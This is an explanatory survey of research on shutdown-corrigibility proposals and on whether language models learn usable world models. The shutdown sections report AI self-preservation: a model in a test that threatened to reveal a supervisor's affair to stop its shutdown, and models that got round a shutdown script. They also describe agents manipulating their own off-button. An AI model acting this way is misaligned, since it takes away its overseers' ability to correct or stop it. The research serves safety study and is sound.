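Judges who see only a model's outputs will sometimes approve a bad plan. If the vault's owners notice halfway through, they need to be able to stop the planner and fix it, but the planner may have a reason to prevent this. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with such corrections despite having an incentive to resist them. A corrigible system lets its programmers change it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports the failure. It also makes sure that any systems it builds are corrigible.

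A planner whose goal is to keep a diamond safe will usually expect to do this better while it is running, so it has an incentive to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. To plan that resistance, it has to predict what the shutdown button does, so planned resistance is a danger only in systems with a predictive world model. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove the incentive. The proposals all use the word "corrigibility", but they assume very different things about what is inside the agent.

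### Compensating the agent for shutdown

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would take control of the detonator or the person, so the paper proposes making the AI indifferent to whether it is destroyed.

Soares and colleagues write this as a formula. *U*ɴ is the agent's normal goal and *U*s is a goal that rewards shutting down. After a first action *a*, the agent gets *U*ɴ if nobody presses the button and *U*s + *f*(*a*) if somebody does, where

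*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ɴ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*s | press, *a*]

Suppose the planner's expected score is 10 if nobody presses the button and 4 if somebody does. The planner would gain 6 by preventing a press that was otherwise certain. Adding a compensation of 6 when the button is pressed makes both outcomes worth 10, so the planner no longer gains anything by preventing the press.

Suppose the planner's forecasts change with context. It forecasts 4 for the pressed branch when it calculates the compensation, but 7 when it chooses what to do. A press is then worth 7 + 6 = 13, so the compensation is 3 too high and the planner has a motive to get somebody to press the button. If the two forecasts were swapped, the planner would have an equally strong motive to prevent a press.

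Utility indifference depends on a coherent, predictive world model. The model's forecasts have to cover what follows from each action with and without a button press, but they don't have to be accurate. If the planner consistently forecasts 4 when the truth is 7, it will still value the two branches equally. Designers can't avoid this dependence by fixing the compensation in advance, because the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that started out indifferent and then won the lottery would have a new reason to stay on.

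Even with perfect forecasts, two problems remain. The first is that until the agent sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it behaves exactly as if it believed nobody would, as Soares and colleagues prove. The second follows from the first: the agent won't accept even a tiny loss of performance to make sure that the machines it builds also shut down. If it is writing software for robot guards, and a version that ignores the button is very slightly faster, the agent will choose that version, however much damage the guards might do after someone presses the button.

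The other problem is that the agent can gain by "managing the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 on average if it only watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The compensation makes a press worth 10 too, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead do something destructive whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

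Soares and colleagues think that reasoning instead about what would have happened without a press might fix the second problem, but they consider the first harder. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman proves that a modified agent can meet six requirements, including one about the machines it builds, but the proof relies on a favourable environment and some physical safeguards. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference secures a weak form of obedience to shutdown if people stay vigilant, caution has no downside, and the agent remains able to obey whatever it did earlier. That last condition also covers the machines the agent has built, so the proof comes close to assuming that the first problem is already solved.

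### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) derives deference from the agent's uncertainty about what people want. In the game, a robot doesn't know how much its plan is worth to a person. It can carry out the plan at once, which means disabling its off switch; propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

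Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person always allows good plans and stops bad ones, waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. The table shows what happens if the person sometimes chooses wrongly.

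| Robot's estimate that the plan is good | How often the person chooses wrongly | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Never | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 10% | 2 | 5 |
| 60% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 100% | Never | 10 | 10 |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse if the person is perfectly rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain has no reason to wait for someone who makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, with an imperfectly rational person, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

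Sometimes a robot shouldn't defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They also find that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful.

This argument depends on the robot having belief-like states. The robot must estimate how much the person values the plan, revise that estimate when the person reaches for the switch, and act on it. It must also represent the person as someone who chooses for reasons. If it treats a press of the switch as a random event, waiting never beats the better of its other two options. A chatbot that writes "I'm not sure what you want" doesn't meet these conditions unless the uncertainty also affects what it does. Anyone can fit an off switch to a system without belief-like states, but the proof gives no reason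 to expect that system to leave the switch alone, so the dependence on these states is a guarantee dependence.

Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty wouldn't be enough to make an agent accept correction. An agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this by making the robot uncertain about the person's real preferences, so that when the person presses the switch, the robot has evidence against whatever it was planning to do. But *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) objects that the robot must then have the goal of serving those preferences, and giving it that goal seems to require solving the alignment problem first.

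Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the robot has another way to learn what the person wants, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes another problem, which arises even when the person is rational and both sides want the same outcome. If each sees only part of the situation, the robot may have a reason to avoid shutdown, for instance because it has seen something the person hasn't that makes its plan a good one. The robot can always defer to a rational person who is fully informed, but the vault's owners need help because they lack full information.

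### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid shutdown without predicting it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so it gets nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside.

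Orseau and Armstrong want a robot that learns as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's actions, and ask which learning rules ignore the override. Q-learning, a standard method, stores a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*. After the robot acts, receives reward *r* and arrives in a new state *s*′, it updates the value:

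*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here α is the learning rate, γ discounts later rewards as before, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. Another method, Sarsa, uses the same formula but replaces the maximum with the value of the action the robot takes next.

Suppose a robot guard enters a corridor, where continuing its patrol is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. Let *r* be 0 and γ be 0.9. Q-learning moves the value of entering the corridor towards 0.9 × 10 = 9, even if an operator then forces the robot to stop, because the update uses the best available action. Sarsa moves the value towards 9 when nobody interrupts and towards 0 when somebody does. If the operator interrupts half the time, Sarsa's value settles at about 4.5, and the robot will prefer any route worth more than that.

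Interruptions need not affect what a robot learns through Q-learning, because the method is off-policy: it learns the value of the best actions even while the robot follows other ones. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change gives Sarsa the same property. After an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. Their proofs for both methods assume a finite number of states and require the robot to keep trying every action, so operators can't interrupt it every time from the start.

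Safe interruptibility does not require a world model. Q-learning has this property, and its table stores a number for each action but no prediction of the next state. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a version of this result for an idealised agent that plans with explicit models, so a system with a world model can have the property too.

The main objection to safe interruptibility is that it only stops training from rewarding the avoidance of shutdown. Thornley and colleagues point out that an agent might still generalise to resisting shutdown after training. The property also fails for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action according to the rewards that follow. Developers commonly use these methods to train language models. In a 2017 experiment by Leike and others, an agent trained with Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while one trained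 with the policy-gradient method A2C learned to resist it. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether such methods could be made safe. The repair to Sarsa is mildly encouraging, but it depended on stored action values, which policy-gradient methods don't need.

### No preference about when to stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that care how well they do before shutdown but have no preference about when shutdown happens. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. Thornley and colleagues define preference entirely by choice, so an agent prefers one trajectory to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

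To train this pattern, they put an agent through many runs of the same small grid, in which it collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. In run *i*, a coin of value *c* earns a reward of

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where λ is between 0 and 1, *N* is the number of earlier runs of the length the agent has chosen, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most that an agent could collect in a run of that length. Take λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths. After ten short runs, another short run multiplies the reward by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while a long one multiplies it by 0.9⁻⁵, or about 1.69. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't simply alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible either way.

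They measure neutrality about length by the entropy of the agent's choices,

−Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) log₂ Pr(*L* = *l*)

which is 1 if the agent chooses evenly between two lengths and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the fraction of the available coins that it collects, given the length it chose. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, later extended the experiments to neural networks and language models, and tested them on new grids and prompts.

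| System | Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, one grid | Conventional reward | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Simple agent, one grid | POST reward | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Neural network (PPO), new grids | Conventional reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Neural network (PPO), new grids | POST reward | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, new prompts | No extra training | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, new prompts | POST reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |

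Thornley argues that an agent trained to choose at random shouldn't also resist shutdown at random. Real actions usually change the probabilities of different trajectory lengths and seldom fix the length outright. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies that the agent never gives anything up to shift those probabilities. An agent that did would be like someone who lets a coin decide between two options and then spends money on biasing the coin. Resisting shutdown nearly always requires giving something up, so the agent shouldn't do it.

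One version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests this with prompts such as a request to draft a mayor's speech. The chance of early shutdown is 60%, and the speech will score 4 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes later. The model can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the effort lowers both scores by a point. Making the effort raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, but it makes the speech worse whichever shutdown time occurs, so a neutral agent would refuse. The average probability that the model would make such an effort fell after training, from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. Another version of the paper also compares the trained models with ones fine-tuned on a conventional reward. Across four language models, the share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower in the trained models.

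POST is a pattern of choices and needs no world model, but the argument that it prevents resistance to shutdown depends on one. An agent can refuse to give anything up to delay shutdown only if it can tell that an action would cause a delay. This requirement is less demanding than that of utility indifference, which needs two forecasts to balance exactly. The prompts stated all the probabilities and scores, so the experiment didn't test whether the models could work them out.

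In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that POST makes agents much less useful. If pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five and brings more coins within reach, the trained agent will press it only half the time, however valuable the extra coins are. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares only runs of the same length. Thornley and colleagues chose that measure deliberately, since an agent that always chose the longer run might also resist shutdown. They can also reply that agents in the real world will rarely face such a clean choice of length. But some usefulness is still lost in the case of the mayor's speech, where the neutral agent gives up half a point.

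### Training language models to accept shutdown

Developers could also train deference directly, by rewarding a model for deferring to people and penalising it for avoiding shutdown. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Christiano argues that this could make corrigibility a stable attractor, a disposition that persists once training has established it. The rewards and penalties depend only on the model's behaviour.

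Tests of language models in 2025 gave mixed results. Thorstad recounts one in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad also describes a larger study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only with an instruction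 that shutdown should override everything else.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown altogether when the prompt explained that they should comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Resistance also disappeared when the prompt said that a more capable system would replace them. This suggests that the models were trying to finish the task under conflicting instructions rather than survive. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the shutdown and that most of the 13 models gave little cause for concern. Still, developers can't rely on a disposition that depends this much on wording. The results also don't show how newer models behave.

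Krakovna and Kramar raised a theoretical objection in 2023, which Thorstad also discusses. Training constrains a model only in the situations it encounters during training. They assume that the model is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits the training data. If one of these functions favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state that the model could keep returning to produces another function that fits the data equally well. This second function favours staying on if the model gives enough weight to future rewards. When there are many such states, most of the functions that fit the training data favour avoiding shutdown.

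Thorstad replies that the candidates aren't equally likely, because models learn features that carry over to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one, and a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may recognise a new request as the same kind of thing. The reply is plausible, but it makes any guarantee from trained deference depend on the model's representations. An explicit request to stop is easy to recognise, but to avoid cutting the power to the room where the button is, a model would have to predict that this would keep its owners from stopping it.

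## Whether models represent the world: board games, places and dates

Eliciting latent knowledge, retargeting a search and conditioning a predictor all depend on networks learning representations of the world, as does any guarantee from trained deference. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next item in a sequence, and some critics doubt that this is enough to produce such representations. A network might predict well from surface statistics, meaning correlations between items, without representing whatever produced the sequence.

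Board games are a convenient place to test this because researchers know the exact state of the board after every move.

### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A game record lists only the squares the players chose. Working out whether the next move is legal requires knowing the discs' current colours, which may have changed many times during the game.

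In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million of these lists. (Three of these researchers later wrote the definition of a world model that uses the robot vacuum.) A program generated the games by choosing legal moves at random. The network started with random parameters and no information about the rules or the existence of a board. It is tiny by current standards, with 25.3 million parameters according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a later study of the same network.

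After training, Othello-GPT's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. This removed about a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%, so the model hadn't simply memorised games.

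They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Since an untrained network also passes on some information about the moves, the gap suggests that training produced a representation of the board and that the probes weren't reconstructing it by themselves.

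To test whether the network used this representation, the researchers edited it. Suppose there is a black disc on C4, a white disc on D4 and nothing on E4, and it is black's turn. Black can play E4 because that traps the white disc. If D4 were black, E4 would trap nothing in that row. The researchers adjusted the activations until the probe classified a disc as the opposite colour, without changing the list of moves, then checked which moves the network predicted.

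If the edited board had *N* legal moves, they took the network's top *N* predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for predictions made without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, where no sequence of legal moves could produce the edited board, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The network couldn't have memorised the right moves for these impossible boards, so this is strong evidence that it calculates legal moves from its representation of the board.

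### Why the linear probes failed

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why linear probes for black and white discs had failed. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. The current player's discs are black on black's turns and white on white's turns, so a probe for black would have to read the same direction one way on odd moves and the opposite way on even moves, which a single linear formula can't do.

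Linear probes got 99.6% of squares right when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% when the labels were colours. The new labels also made editing easier. Adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per case, and adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

Anyone who plans to read a model with probes should worry that the first linear probes missed a simple, linear world model because the researchers had labelled the board in slightly the wrong terms. With Othello, they could keep trying until the probes' outputs matched the known board. The owners of the vault might get the same poor result from a predictor that represents tampering in unfamiliar terms as from one that doesn't represent it at all.

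Nanda and colleagues also worked out part of how the network calculates the board. A disc never leaves an Othello board, so any square in the list of moves must be occupied. The network collects this information by partway through the first layer, where a probe can distinguish empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time. The network also records which discs the latest move flipped, and removing this information changes its predictions accordingly.

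The network can also find legal moves without first working out the complete board. If it always worked out the board before the moves, the complete board would be readable at an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves were often readable first. By then there are few empty squares left and most of them may be legal, so simpler rules could be enough. Edits to the board representation still worked in 1,000 late positions, with 0.11 errors per case, so the network was using the board there too. The edits show that the representation affects the output, but the network could also be using many shortcuts, and the edits don't show whether those add up to one coherent model.

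### Chess games between people

Othello-GPT learned less from real games than from artificial ones. When the researchers trained it on about 130,000 games between human players, the best nonlinear probes misclassified 9.4% of squares. World models may form only when the data are artificial, or there may have been too few games.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tested whether language models represent the board by training two networks to read 16 million human chess games as text, one character at a time. The larger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for a network with random weights.

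Karvonen then found a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the network's internal board. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without the edit, illegal moves were usually attempts to move the missing piece.

Part of this improvement could come from the network avoiding the deleted piece. But the network also began to make moves that were illegal on the real board, such as moving its queen onto a square where one of its own pawns still stood, as a player would if the square were empty. The edit was imperfect, since deleting one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct.

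The network had also learned to represent the players' skill, which isn't shown on the board. A linear probe could tell games between players rated below 1550 from games between players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on a network with random weights. When Karvonen extracted a direction for skill and added it to the activations during games that began with 20 random moves, the network's win rate against a weak setting of Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2%.

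The network probably predicted poor moves because random moves look like the work of poor players. The skill probe classed 99.4% of these games as low-skill. The network could play better than it did, so someone who watched only its moves would have underestimated it. This is a small example of latent knowledge. It also supports the assumption behind conditioning a predictor, that a model trained to continue a text will infer something about its author.

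### Seven language models and a taxi

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of artificial games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary language often made a model slower to learn the game.

They avoided probes because probes can pick up misleading correlations. Instead, they looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and measured how similar the activations were after the mapping. The similarity was 74% to 93% for artificial games when they gave the mapping matched examples, and 73% to 97% when they didn't. They consider this stronger evidence of a world model than the earlier probe results.

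That seems too generous. After learning from only 20,000 games, the models in this comparison still made illegal moves about 27% to 38% of the time in artificial games, so what they had in common wasn't enough to play Othello reliably. Two models could also share a representation of which squares are near each other, or of how far the game has gone, without either representing the discs correctly. The comparison involved no edits to the board, so it provides little evidence about whether the models use their representations.

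A larger world gives stronger results. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a network that other researchers had trained on random walks through Manhattan. Each sequence gave a taxi's starting point, destination and turns. The taxi's current position was decodable with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi's encoded position to one next to its destination, then checked whether the network's next move would reach the destination from there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. One success per intersection is a lenient standard, but a network that didn't use the encoded position would be unlikely to meet it so often.

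They also activated the representation of an intersection, gave the network a move, and looked at which intersection's representation grew the most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the intersection the move leads to. This suggests that the network stores the present state and also some of the results of actions, which the Othello edits didn't test for.

A separate internal "compass" records the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the taxi still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. A network can therefore have and use a map but still need something else to navigate.

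### A map of the world in Llama-2

These networks learned almost nothing except a game or a city. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for representations of location and time in Llama-2, a family of language models trained on ordinary text. They gave the models the names of places, people, works and news events, and recorded the activations at the end of each name. Linear probes predicted each place's latitude and longitude, or each event's date, from these activations.

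They scored the probes by

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is the true value, *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. A probe that does worse than the average gets a negative score.

| Dataset | Number of names | *R*², 7 billion parameters | *R*², 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
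| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones on places and historical figures, so a linear formula can recover most of the information. Larger models scored higher on every dataset. Asking for the location in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting random words before the name lowered the scores.

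Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the map they found might exist only in their probe, which learns from true coordinates. If the model recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could still assign every French place to the middle of France.

To check, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without one country's places and then tested them on that country. For each place tested, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the correct location than the place itself. For the largest model, this averaged 16%, compared with 7% when the training data included the country and 50% for guessing. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and the probe memorises how to convert them to latitude and longitude.

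Gurnee and Tegmark's evidence that the model uses its representations of places and dates comes from individual neurons. Setting one neuron that tracks dates to various values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Switching off a neuron that tracks location worsened the model's predictions in sentences such as one that calls Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. These effects are real but coarse, since predicting "Europe" requires knowing only the continent. They "conjecture, but do not show" that such features underlie a fuller causal world model.

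### How much of the map is in the words

Places in the same country tend to appear in text with many of the same words, such as the names of its language, currency and politicians. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) asked how much of the result could come from these associations alone.

Barenholtz used static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, that summarises which other words it occurs with. The vector for "Paris" is the same in an article about France as in an article about Paris, Texas. To represent a name with several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors. No network processes the name, so no step in the method could use a world model.

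Linear probes on these averages reached an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59 on the dataset of places, depending on the set of vectors and the coordinate, and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year in which a historical figure died. Averaging Llama-2's own input vectors, before the network had processed them, gave similar results for places, 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. Under the robot-vacuum definition, which excludes whatever a probe could read directly from the input, only the improvement from these scores to about 0.88 counts as learned.

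An averaged name vector does not reliably identify which place the name refers to, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for identified places. These come from the words around links to each place's Wikipedia article and from the other articles linked with it. The table gives results for the places that have such a vector and includes Pythia, another family of language models, for comparison.

| Representation | *R*², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude | Median error |
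|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Vectors for identified places | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Even a score near 0.9 doesn't require a detailed map. Suppose a probe can recover only each city's country, France for Marseille and Lille and Australia for Darwin and Melbourne. It predicts the average latitude of each pair, 47° north for the French cities and 25° south for the Australian ones. These predictions are off by about 4° for each French city and 13° for each Australian one, and they don't show which city in either pair is further north. The probe's *R*² is still 0.94, because the two countries are so far apart in latitude.

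Barenholtz ran the same comparison on the full dataset. A predictor that assigned each place the average position of all places in its true country scored an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. These scores were higher than Llama-2's, even though the predictor could not distinguish between places in the same country. Replacing Llama-2's predictions with their average for each country also raised its score, from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude. *R*² here therefore mostly measures whether the probe has found the right country.

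Llama-2 is still substantially more accurate. Its median error is less than a third of the error from the vectors for identified places, even though those vectors are already matched to the right place and Llama-2 has to identify the place from its name. *R*² understates the difference because it squares the errors, so a few badly misplaced names can outweigh many accurate predictions.

Another of Barenholtz's tests also favours the language model. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear formula could predict from a place's country. A new probe could still partly order places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the static vectors could predict lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 has some finer geographic information that averaged word vectors don't supply, at least in a linear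 form.

Barenholtz also held out whole continents when training the probes. Every representation failed this test, scoring below zero on both latitude and longitude. For example, when a probe on Llama-2 was trained without any places in the Americas, its longitude estimates for those places were typically off by more than 150°.

This failure is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to read a model in cases where nobody has labels, but it is weaker evidence that the model has no map. If the model uses its own coordinates, as Gurnee and Tegmark suggest, the probe has to learn how to convert them to latitude and longitude from the continents it was trained on, and the conversion may be wrong elsewhere. Longitude also wraps around the globe, which a linear formula can't capture. When Barenholtz held out periods of history instead, the word vectors again scored below zero, but Llama-2 scored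 0.19.

Barenholtz concludes only that accurate decoding, even on new names, can't settle whether language models have world models. The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. The study doesn't cover evidence from interventions, because a static vector has no computation to intervene on.

### Interventions in language models

The remaining uncertainty is whether models use these representations, and experiments on language models have begun to address it. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave sentences such as "The cup is above the table" to a version of Llama-3.2. They found directions in its activations for relations such as "above" and "left", and report that adding these directions shifted the model's output towards the matching relation.

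However, they counted an edit as successful if the output contained the right words. Adding a direction for "left" might change the model's representation of where the cup is, or it might only make the model more likely to write "left". A stricter test would check for consequences of the new position, as the Othello experiments did with legal moves.

The neat geometry Tehenan and colleagues report also depends on reducing the activations to a few dimensions. The direction for "above and right" should be close to the sum of the directions for "above" and "right". In the two-dimensional cases, the angle between that direction and the sum averaged 67° in the full activations and 6° in the reduced ones.

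*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested a fact more like the ones the vault's owners care about, namely whether a file was locked. Qwen3-8B acted as an agent working with files, and a probe identified the file's state with a score of 98% to 99%, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers then took pairs of situations that differed in the file's state and copied part of the activations from one to the other. Copying the component along a single direction shifted the answer about as much as copying all the activations at that point, while random directions had no effect. The researchers warn that this shows the direction is enough to change the answer, but doesn't show that the model relies on it alone.

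The prompt in that experiment ended with a question about the file, so the result doesn't show that the model kept track of the lock before it was asked. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that models generally do. When its models were asked what was in a box after a series of changes, they tended to gather the relevant earlier text at the point of the question instead of updating a full picture after each change. A predictor that worked this way might answer correctly when asked about the diamond, while a probe monitoring the predictor between questions would find nothing about it.

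Whether a model uses a representation can also depend on the prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes building a representation from using it to make a prediction. Its models see observations from which they could infer how the points of a network are connected, and then have to do a different task on that network. The paper reports that worked examples in the prompt lead the models to use the representation. So even if a probe finds a fact in a model on one prompt, that fact may not guide the model's behaviour on another.

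### How far each result goes

The studies differ in how much they establish about the two properties.

| Study | World | Decodable? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Othello board | Yes, with nonlinear probes | Yes, even for impossible boards |
| Nanda and colleagues | Othello board | Yes, with linear probes | Yes, alongside other routes to a legal move |
| Karvonen | Chess board and players' skill | Yes | Yes, with some side effects |
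| Yuan and Søgaard | Othello board | Indirect evidence only | No direct test |
| Beckmann and colleagues | Streets of Manhattan | Yes | Yes |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Places and dates | Yes | For a few neurons, and only coarsely |
| Barenholtz | Places and years of death | Yes, though much of it from word associations | Outside the study |
| Tehenan and colleagues | Positions of objects | Yes | Suggestive, because word matching is a weak test |
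| *Computation, Not Memory* | Whether a file is locked | Yes | Yes, once the prompt asks |

The evidence from small games is the strongest because researchers can check it completely. They know what is on every square of the board, and the list of moves doesn't state the colours that the probes recover. The rules also determine exactly how the legal moves should change after an edit, even on boards that could never occur in real play. Researchers can't check an edit to a place as completely, because nobody can list exactly which sentences Llama-2 should produce if Marseille were in Norway.

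But the features that make the games easy to test also limit what we can conclude from them. A network that has to predict legal Othello moves needs the colours of the discs on nearly every turn and has little else to learn, whereas a language model can predict most sentences about Marseille without knowing its latitude. The games show that training on sequences can produce a world model that a network uses. They don't show how often ordinary text creates the same pressure to learn one, or whether it would do so for something as rarely described as a diamond that has been swapped for a fake.

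## Whether the learned world models are coherent

A network that represents a board and uses that representation may still lack a consistent model of the game, and tests that check one move at a time can easily miss the inconsistency.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show how misleading such tests can be with a version of Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column has room. Now suppose the columns are 1,000 discs high, and a predictor ignores the game and gives each column a probability of 1/7 every time. A column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of possible boards with no full column is

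(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

On all of those boards, any move the predictor names is legal. It scores over 99% and contains no information about the board.

Differences between boards may show up only several moves later. Suppose column 3 holds 998 discs on one board and 400 on another. All seven moves are legal on both, but playing column 3 three times in a row is legal only on the second. Vafa and colleagues prove that a predictor has recovered the whole game if it gives exactly the right set of next moves after every possible sequence. Being right nearly all the time does not guarantee this.

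### Compression and distinction

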